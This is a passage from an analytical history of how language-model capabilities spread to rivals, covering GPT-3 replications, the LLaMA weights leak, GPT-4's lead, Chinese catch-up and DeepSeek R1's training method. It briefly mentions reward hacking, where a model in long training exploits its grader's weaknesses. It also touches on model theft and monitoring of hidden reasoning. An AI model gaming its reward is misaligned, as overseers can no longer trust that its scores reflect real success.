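| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | None |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google (US) | None |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta (US) | Researchers, on application |
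| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience (international) | Anyone |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (China) | On application |

The three Chinese models all came out before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

DeepMind matched GPT-3 with Gopher after seven months, but it published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, and university researchers could not examine the inner workings of such a model until May 2022. The common claim that rivals quickly replicated GPT-3 is therefore true only of the seven-month gap. Even there, "replicated" is the wrong word, because DeepMind was trying to do better than OpenAI, and Gopher had 280 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion.

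Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models from other developers before OPT-175B. All nine came from incremental research, in which the developers changed the size, language or training method. He suspects that most of them could have copied GPT-3 but had little reason to, because a model that beats GPT-3, or works in Korean or Chinese, is more useful and easier to publish.

OPT-175B only just qualified as a replication. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which was the largest gap Cottier allowed. He admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. With a slightly stricter one, GPT-3 would not have counted as replicated until after May 2022. GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3, but access to its weights also required approval. In mid-November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download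 a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. LLaMA's weights leaked a few months later.

Both measures also start after OpenAI's lead began. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. Gopher finished in December 2020. If he is right, OpenAI reached this level about 14 months before DeepMind, although the papers on the two models came out 19 months apart. These figures all fit Bostrom's expectation of a few months to a few years, but his range was so wide that the fit is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

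### Why the copy cost so much less

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million in compute for GPT-3 (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), about a seventh as much. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the estimated totals are $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta ($4 million to $10 million). Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

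Most of the saving may have come from better chips. Meta used NVIDIA's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. A follower gets this benefit by waiting, without learning anything from the leader. Published methods and free software also made the work easier.

Meta had already trained OPT-175B on GPT-3's pattern when DeepMind published its work on Chinchilla in March 2022. That work showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer acting on this finding could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, so Meta could have saved more compute than it did.

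OpenAI's paper also helped, because it listed GPT-3's hyperparameters. These are settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Finding good values takes many trials, and a bad choice can ruin a large training run. Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters saves a replicator about 8% of its total compute cost (1% to 20%), or roughly $440,000 for a project like Meta's, which is much less than the saving from newer chips.

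Meta's project took only 78 days, including 33 for the training run, so most of the 23 months had passed before anyone at Meta started work on the model. A developer with enough money could probably have made a copy much sooner, though at a higher cost and with worse tools.

### What held the followers back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle and expertise as the second. Successful projects needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. He is 85% confident that in the first two years every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million in capital, alone or with partners. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary insights were public.

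The importance of expertise is harder to rank because salaries understate it. Training a model of this size requires spreading the work over hundreds of chips and diagnosing failed runs, which few people had done. Every team that succeeded had at least ten people, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which drew on many volunteers and academics.

Money and skill could also partly substitute for each other. Cottier thought that a developer with only about $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven companies had, while one with $10 million could have made more mistakes and still succeeded.

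Cottier's evidence includes two disappointing projects. PanGu-α, a Chinese model with about 200 billion weights, did not get enough training for its size. Its developers may have run out of time or money, or run into a fault they couldn't fix, and Cottier thinks these explanations are about equally likely. The other project is GPT-NeoX, from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that Leahy helped found. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3, and CoreWeave, a young cloud company, let it use its chips for free in return for help testing them. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, and it got no closer to GPT-3's size.

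Sid Black, a lead contributor to EleutherAI, told Cottier that compute became the bottleneck and that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. This only partly fits the objection that EleutherAI could have gone beyond 20 billion weights but chose not to, in which case its stopping there would reflect its members' priorities more than the difficulty of copying GPT-3. Black later put the chance that the group already had the necessary skill at 40% to 50%. Cottier thought this overconfident, because the group never faced the problems of a full-size run, but he still gave it more than a 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start.

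Black's account supports ranking compute as the main constraint. It also weakens the evidence that expertise was a constraint, because the group ran out of chips, so it is unclear whether it had enough skill to continue with more of them.

### What Google and DeepMind were missing

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that before GPT-3 they lacked only the conviction that such models were useful and that making them larger would bring predictable gains. OpenAI made part of that case in a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how a model's prediction errors fall as compute, data and size increase. GPT-3 then demonstrated the gains in practice.

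His evidence for this demonstration effect is mostly testimony and timing. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. Such a project took less than a year, but no other developer announced a GPT-3-like model for a year after the GPT-3 paper appeared, which suggests that the later projects began after its publication.

Some of the testimony suggests the opposite. Irving also said that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising.

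Cottier estimated how long others would have taken without OpenAI's papers. He first estimated when people would have expected a model like GPT-3, based on the growth of training compute up to early 2020 and one researcher's opinion. GPT-3 appeared about 11 months (5 to 17) before that date. He then shortened the figure because of comments like Turc's and because large companies were already taking more interest in language models. His final estimate was that anyone else would have taken six months (1 to 18) to develop a model with GPT-3's abilities.

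The interval is wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had planned. Even so, the estimate makes independent discovery look more important than the case studies alone suggest. He found no clear case of it among the GPT-3-like models, but if another team would have made the same discovery within about six months anyway, OpenAI's papers had only reached the others first. By not publishing, OpenAI would have gained perhaps half a year over Google and DeepMind, much less than the several years for which Kokotajlo, in 2019, imagined a project hoarding such an idea.

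Publicity is first on Cottier's list of things that sped followers up, and most of it came from the product. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and published it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks, then rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access to the interface began posting examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working software. A company that wants customers will find it hard to avoid this kind of publicity.

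It is less clear whom the excitement influenced. Researchers at DeepMind and Google could understand the paper without it, and Cottier could not tell whether they had reacted to the paper, the excitement or earlier rumors. The excitement may have mattered more to companies and funders that did not follow language research closely.

### How Megatron made copying easier

Sponsored compute is second on the list. CoreWeave provided it to EleutherAI, and French research agencies provided €3 million to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. Sponsorship let smaller groups approach OpenAI's 2020 level, but no Western project that relied on it overtook the leaders of 2022.

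Free software for large-scale training comes third. It is also the best example of the diffusion cascade that Cottier described.

GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, and an A100 chip has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer has to divide the model among many chips and keep them all busy while they exchange results. OpenAI had solved this problem for GPT-3 but did not release its software or explain how it worked. NVIDIA solved it separately. Its researchers started from GPT-2's published design, scaled it up to the 8-billion-weight Megatron, and released the code in 2019. In 2021 they published another paper, on dividing a model among thousands of chips, and added its methods to the code.

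Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on that code. Black found it frustrating to work with but very fast. Gokaslan told Shevlane that with the original version and enough money, a high school student could train a model like GPT-2. The code did little to reduce the cost of chips, but it meant a project needed fewer rare specialists.

EleutherAI also built and publicly released the Pile, a large collection of text, and Meta later used part of it to train OPT-175B. Each of these releases helped other groups with a different part of the work, and OpenAI could not have prevented this by guarding GPT-3's weights more closely.

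The cascade mainly helped smaller developers. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months (range one to six months) and OPT-175B by about two weeks (range one to six weeks). He thinks Google and DeepMind gained hardly anything from such code because they had their own. Early strategy writers usually asked how far the second project was behind the first. In 2020, the second project needed only an idea to get started, while those further back needed money, tools and cheaper chips.

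### Theft, hiring and the forecast of secrecy

Cottier's study left out leaks and espionage as not yet relevant, but he asked Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, whether he knew of hackers obtaining datasets or trained models. Ladish could name only a security exercise in which a Microsoft team had stolen a model. Cottier also cites an interview in which Nova DasSarma, who also worked on security at Anthropic, could not think of a stolen model offhand but pointed out that a victim might have kept quiet. Cottier expected the temptation to steal models to grow as they improved and companies kept them closed, and wrote that a skilled group of hackers might at some point find it cheaper to steal a model than to train one.

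The study may also give hiring too little weight, because it could count only announced models. Former members of the GPT-3 team helped found Anthropic in 2021. They may have matched GPT-3 in private well before OPT-175B appeared, without needing a demonstration or Meta's published notes.

In all of Cottier's case studies, the developers had published their training process, the model's design and its hyperparameters. He doubted this would last, because he expected commercial advantage to outweigh the benefits of openness, such as easier hiring. Rethink Priorities gave a 70% chance that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years, and a 65% chance that Google would release fewer of its best ones.

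Cottier's prediction soon proved right, and the 70% probability he gave it now looks cautious. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data, compute and methods, citing competition and safety. Google merged its AI teams with DeepMind that year and has kept the weights of its main Gemini models private, though it releases those of smaller models. Bostrom had said in 2017 that companies might become less open once their results became valuable.

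He also gave a 70% chance that over the following five years at least one developer would stay within about a year of the best language models and deliberately share what it had. That forecast was also holding in early 2026, when open-weight models were about four to six months behind the leaders. He expected the leaders' secrecy to prompt such releases, as it already had with OPT-175B and BLOOM. The developers of both models complained that too few researchers could study large models.

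## The LLaMA leak, open weights and the race to match GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code for running them and a paper on how it had trained them. As with OPT-175B the year before, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial license. The weights leaked, and a week after the announcement anyone could download them.

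### How the weights got out

Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Meta considered applications for access one by one from universities, governments, civil society groups and company laboratories. It seems to have sent each successful applicant a personal download link. Someone then turned the files into a torrent, which lets people download a large file in pieces from one another without a central server. A link to it appeared on the message board 4chan on March 3.

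Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model, described the next few days in an interview he posted online as shawwn. He started downloading the torrent and found it would take more than 16 hours. He looked through the files that had already arrived, and one contained the leaker's own download link, which still worked and was much faster. Presser told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later he had put a full copy on a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads, and he assumed thousands of people used it. He thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee.

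An engineer with an official copy compared it with the leaked one and told reporters that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not discuss the leak's source but acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

Meta then tried to have the copies removed. Hugging Face took some down on March 6. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, which held a script for downloading the weights. GitHub removed it and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all, but the torrent kept working.

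A person who was allowed to have the LLaMA weights leaked them, so nobody had to break into Meta's computers or recruit a spy. In a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak predictable, given how little Meta seemed to have done to prevent it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had chosen them.

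The leak also revealed few secrets. Meta's paper had already described the models' design and listed the publicly available training data, which included Books3, a collection of books that Presser had put together for EleutherAI's Pile. The weights saved recipients the cost of training. Meta had used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train the largest LLaMA. That was less than twice as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3 and about a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 11 days after the leak. On Epoch AI's index, the largest LLaMA scores 109.7 and GPT-4 scores 126.2.

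### What people built on LLaMA

LLaMA's smallest version could run on an ordinary computer once people compressed it. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, explains that this version takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that used this rounding. Within days people were running LLaMA on laptops and even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, where it was far too slow to be useful.

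LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford group added this training cheaply. The group started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written, and gave some of them as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The model generated 52,000 new instructions with answers for less than $500. The group then trained the smallest LLaMA on these for three hours, which cost less than $100.

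In a blind test, five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and covered single requests such as writing an email. Taori and colleagues warned that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. They soon took their public demo offline because of the hosting cost and a weak content filter.

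Alpaca was an early public example of a cheap distillation of a commercial language model. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competing ones, which was one reason Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research. In an online discussion of *Alpaca*, a commenter quoted Yudkowsky, who thought people had not realized "what a big deal" it was. He argued that a company selling broad access to its model was letting competitors nearly copy it without collecting their own training examples. In 2008 he had expected AI systems with different designs to have great difficulty sharing what they had learned. Alpaca learned from OpenAI's model for $600, although it acquired only a small part of that model's abilities.

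Others soon made the process even cheaper. A developer named Eric Wang repeated Alpaca's training within hours on a single consumer graphics card, using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments to them. People could share the adjustments without distributing Meta's weights, so Meta's license did little to prevent this.

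Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought these projects had changed the competition. His internal memo circulated at Google in early April, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau argued that neither company had a moat, Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage over competitors, because outsiders were improving small free models in weeks for about $100 at a time and could build on each other's work. He also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and that very large models were slowing Google down.

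Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sernau's best evidence came from tests in which people chose between two chatbots' answers. In one, they preferred ChatGPT only 51.7% of the time over a free model called Open Assistant. But people chatting about everyday things may not notice a difference that shows up on harder tasks. Vicuna, another model he praised, was a 13-billion-weight LLaMA trained further on conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Epoch AI gives Vicuna a score of 93.9, compared with 99.9 for the LLaMA it started from. These scores are uncertain enough that Vicuna may have been no worse, but there is no sign that it was more capable, and it had probably learned mainly to answer like a chatbot.

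### How much the leak itself caused

Without the leak, the public would still have had models like these within months. Stanford did not need the leak to build Alpaca, which it made under Meta's research license, and it asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. Other companies were also training small models from scratch and releasing them for free, and in July 2023 Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and use it for most commercial purposes. Epoch AI's scores show roughly when the alternatives became good enough to replace LLaMA.

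| Release date in 2023 | Model | Developer | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Meta | 96.0 |
| February 24 | LLaMA, 65 billion weights | Meta | 109.7 |
| March 20 | Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | Cerebras | 82.3 |
| April 24 | Falcon, 7 billion | Technology Innovation Institute | 94.3 |
| May 5 | MPT, 7 billion | MosaicML | 93.8 |
| May 25 | Falcon, 40 billion | Technology Innovation Institute | 103.9 |
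| July 18 | Llama 2, 70 billion | Meta | 113.6 |

The Cerebras models scored much too low to end outsiders' dependence on LLaMA, although Sernau wrote that they had. Seven weeks after the leak, Falcon's small version came within two points of the small LLaMA. The largest LLaMA had no free replacement until Llama 2 came out, four and a half months after the leak. On these figures, the leak brought public access forward by about two months for small models and four to five months for large ones.

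These estimates assume that the other releases would have happened anyway, which isn't certain. Excitement over the leak may have encouraged rivals to release their models sooner. The leak may also have made Meta more willing to release Llama 2, since it had brought the company thousands of enthusiastic users and caused few documented harms. But Meta had been sharing weights with researchers since 2022, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist already considered open models key to its commercial success.

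A second leak, in January 2024, mattered less. A model called miqu spread through 4chan, and people suspected that it came from Mistral, a French company that had released several open-weight models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in early tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

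Mensch responded mildly to the leak, suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral. Within three months, Mistral and Meta had both released stronger models for free. As with LLaMA, the weights had leaked through someone outside the company who was allowed to have them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that run on computers they control, so their customers have no copy to leak.

### Why companies give weights away

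Bostrom's reasoning about why firms give software away applies to Meta, which earns its money from advertising and so loses few sales by giving a model away. Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner" of the leak because outsiders were improving its design for free, and Meta could use their improvements in its own products.

In the April 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Patel asked what Zuckerberg hoped outsiders would build on Llama 3, Meta's next release. Zuckerberg mentioned smaller, distilled versions. Meta had thought of making some itself, but it was using its chips to train a larger model. If it released the weights, outsiders could do some of that work on their own chips.

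Customers also have reasons to want the weights. Joe Spisak, who managed Llama at Meta, argued in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that a new company should use open models because it would eventually want control. A business that runs the model itself doesn't have to send private data to a supplier, and no supplier can withdraw or change the model. Mistral gave away its smaller models, partly as advertising, and sold access to its larger ones.

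A company that is behind gives up less by releasing its weights, because customers willing to pay for the best model would go elsewhere anyway. That may be why no open-weight model led Epoch AI's index in 2023 or 2024. The early writers asked whether the leader would share and overlooked the companies trying to catch up, which did much of the sharing.

### GPT-4's year in front

OpenAI, by contrast, kept the details of how it built GPT-4 to itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model only as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict text and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. Rivals already knew these methods.

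How long the lead lasted depends on who is counted as a follower.

| First model to score above the March 2023 GPT-4 | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From any other company: Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 29, 2024 | 11½ months |
| With open weights: Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 23, 2024 | 16 months |
| From China: Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 19, 2024 | 18 months |

Epoch AI's dates and scores are less exact than they look. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points above GPT-4, but each score has a margin of error of several points either way. OpenAI's own June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the March version. Llama 3-70B was the first open-weight model to beat the June version, in April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 405B. Google said in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra was better than GPT-4 on most tests, but Epoch AI gives no score for it, so the first match may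 have come slightly earlier.

The delay is also measured from GPT-4's release, but OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it. Claude 3 Opus came out 18 months after GPT-4's training ended, though Anthropic would also have finished training its model some time before release. OpenAI could take this time for testing because no rival was close, which is how Bostrom expected a lead to help with safety.

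It's hard to tell how much of GPT-4's lead came from secrecy. OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about GPT-4, yet rivals took 12 months to announce a model comparable to GPT-3 and 19 to announce a better one. This comparison alone suggests that secrecy didn't extend GPT-4's lead. But rivals were spending far more when GPT-4 came out, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made them much more eager to compete. They might have caught up sooner if OpenAI had published full details of how it built GPT-4.

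GPT-4's size and design may have leaked in July 2023, when SemiAnalysis published what it said were the details. OpenAI has never confirmed them. According to that account, GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its weights every time. If the account is right, Meta reached GPT-4's level with a different design, so keeping GPT-4's design secret would not have stopped it. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument treated a private idea as an advantage until rivals learned it, but rivals may not need the idea if another method works about as well.

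Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4. That was almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and 70 times what Meta had used for the largest LLaMA, and few companies could have paid for it. The need for so much compute is strong evidence against Sernau's idea that cheap improvements to small models would overtake the large ones.

Meta had many of the chips because of Reels, its rival to TikTok. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had been short of chips when it needed to improve Reels' recommendations, so he ordered enough to fix that, then doubled the order in case something else came up. He thought it would involve training large models, but for recommending content. Meta could therefore begin catching up without waiting for a new supply.

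In Epoch AI's analysis, GPT-4 held the lead longer than any later model, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer than a model's, because the company's next model may be the one that takes over first place. OpenAI's o1 series held first place for more than six months from September 2024.

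GPT-4 led for so long partly because the best available score hardly rose. Nobody, including OpenAI, released a clearly better model for a year. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer "reasoning" training. Measured in months, leads shortened when progress sped up, as Kokotajlo's corrected argument predicted. But one long lead is weak evidence, and competition from many more companies by 2025 may also have shortened leads.

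### What people take with them

The founders of Anthropic, the company that ended GPT-4's lead, came from OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research; Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan, first author of the paper on scaling laws. They left more than a year before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so they could not have taken its final recipe with them. But they knew how to plan and run a very large training project, and they were already convinced that a larger model would be better.

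Mistral had a similar start. Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had worked on Chinchilla. His co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA. The three founded Mistral in April 2023 and released a 7-billion-weight model five months later. It scores 111.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the largest LLaMA, which has nine times as many weights. Mistral's next free model, released in December, scores 118.0, over four points above Llama 2. Mistral had overtaken Meta's best open-weight model within eight months of its founding, although Meta released better ones in 2024.

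Papers usually describe what worked, but employees who join a rival also remember what failed. Cottier estimated that failed runs and preliminary experiments made up most of OpenAI's compute bill for GPT-3. A new employee who knows which experiments were a waste of time could save an employer part of that cost. They may also know their old company's plans, which a rival would otherwise learn only when the product comes out.

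Companies can do little to stop departing employees from taking what they know to a rival. Employees who take files can be sued or prosecuted, but they can't leave their experience behind, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid joining a competitor. Sernau thought Google was already sharing everything with OpenAI through the senior researchers it had lost. Until Google could stop them leaving, he wrote, "secrecy is a moot point". He was arguing for more openness and may have exaggerated, but he was well placed to know who was leaving.

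By 2025, companies were competing for researchers much more aggressively. TBPN Digest's *Social Network 2 is officially in development* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported in June that Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI. The three had joined OpenAI from Google DeepMind only about six months earlier.

Meta's results improved after its hiring campaign. At its release in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was about 12 points below the leader on Epoch AI's index and nearly seven months behind. Muse Spark, released a year later, was 6 points and just under five months behind. That fits the idea that hiring helps a company catch up, but Meta was also spending far more on chips and data, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

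Early writers, including Bostrom in 2017, listed staff movement as a channel through which knowledge could reach rivals. Kokotajlo's critics could have given it more weight. Kokotajlo had expected leaks to become only slightly more common as AI progress sped up. But as AI becomes more valuable, rivals offer recruits more money, and people change jobs more readily.

### How far behind China seemed in 2023

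American essays and congressional testimony in 2023 often put Chinese developers two or three years behind. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published that June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that competition with China was a poor reason to avoid regulating AI, because Chinese language models were well behind American ones. People who took this view cited Chinese companies' reliance on published Western research, US export controls on chips, and the burden of censorship.

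That was a fair description of the models available at the time. InternLM-7B, the best Chinese model from the first half of July 2023 that Epoch AI has scored, is 24 points below GPT-4. The gap then closed quickly. In November 2023 a new company, 01.AI, released Yi-34B, which scored above Llama 2 and 9 points below GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was less than a point below GPT-4 in June 2024, and Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4 in September.

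Chinese companies had therefore matched GPT-4 after 18 months, at least six months sooner than a constant lag of two or three years would imply. They may have done it even sooner, since Baidu claimed in October 2023 that its ERNIE 4.0 was as good as GPT-4, but Epoch AI has no score for that model. The index could also overstate how capable the Qwen models are, as it may for other open-weight models.

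Some of the reasons behind the estimates have held up better than others. Chinese companies did rely on Western research, but this held them back less than expected because Meta kept publishing after OpenAI stopped. 01.AI, for example, used the Llama design for Yi-34B and trained its own weights. The chip controls were also weaker at first than they looked. Nvidia could legally sell China slightly modified versions of its best chips until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, so Chinese developers had a year to buy them.

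Alibaba was still behind OpenAI after matching GPT-4. A week before Qwen2.5-72B came out, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, and the better one scored more than seven points higher.

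## DeepSeek and the copying of reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and can correct mistakes or change its approach along the way. OpenAI explained in general terms how it had trained the model but kept the details secret. Ten weeks later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed a similar model, and nine weeks after that it released a better one for free. This is the clearest test so far of how long a secret method protects a lead, because OpenAI acknowledged that it was withholding details and DeepSeek later published how it had caught up.

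### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students. Given one attempt at each problem from the 2024 contest, o1-preview solved 44.6%. o1, a stronger version that OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, solved 9.3%.

OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. It published two charts, one showing that o1's AIME score rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other that the score rose as the model worked longer on each problem. The charts showed rivals that the method worked and that putting more compute into it kept improving the results.

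OpenAI did not explain how it scored o1's attempts, which problems it used, or whether people had written examples of good reasoning for the model to imitate. Three of its researchers discussed o1 in a talk posted in October 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). The published summary of the talk largely repeats the announcement, including how the model breaks problems into steps and corrects errors.

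Users could not read o1's full reasoning either, only a summary that a model had written. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the rest included "competitive advantage", user experience and a wish to monitor the reasoning in unaltered form. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for the hidden text.

### Ten weeks to a preview, nineteen to a release

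DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng. On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek put a model called R1-Lite-Preview on its chatbot site. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model performed as well as o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. The company published its own chart showing that scores rose as the model reasoned at greater length, and it let users read that reasoning in full.

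A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the new model stronger than o1-preview at mathematics, about equal at coding and weaker at other tasks. The writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek had built the preview on a base model smaller than its main model of the time, which had 236 billion weights.

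DeepSeek released the full R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
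| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek had an o1 score. R1's large deficit on SimpleQA suggests that it had less factual knowledge than o1, since a model learns obscure facts mainly from the text used in the first phase of its training. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, provided a more independent check. By January 24, R1 was tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for style.

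The delays of 10 and 19 weeks are much shorter than the 11½ months that rivals took to beat GPT-4. But they start from OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, which it had already safety-tested, so its real head start was longer. R1 also only matched o1. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December, and its reasoning models stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index until the spring, long after others had the method.

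### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's paper describes two models. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, starting from V3-Base, a version of its V3 model that had learned only to continue text. A program checked the model's answer to each training problem. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the model's code on test cases. The model received a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

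DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It chose not to use another neural network as the grader because it had found that a model in long training tends to exploit the grader's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking.

The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. DeepSeek used 16.
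2. The checking program gives each answer *i* a reward, rᵢ.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, Aᵢ, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

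If the model writes four answers in the correct format and only one is right, the format reward is the same for all four and cancels out. The remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. On an easier problem, where three of the four are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore changes the model more than a common one.

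If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems. V3-Base could do this, since R1-Zero's AIME score at the start of training was 15.6%.

The algorithm also limits how far the model can change. For each answer, training tries to increase

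min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

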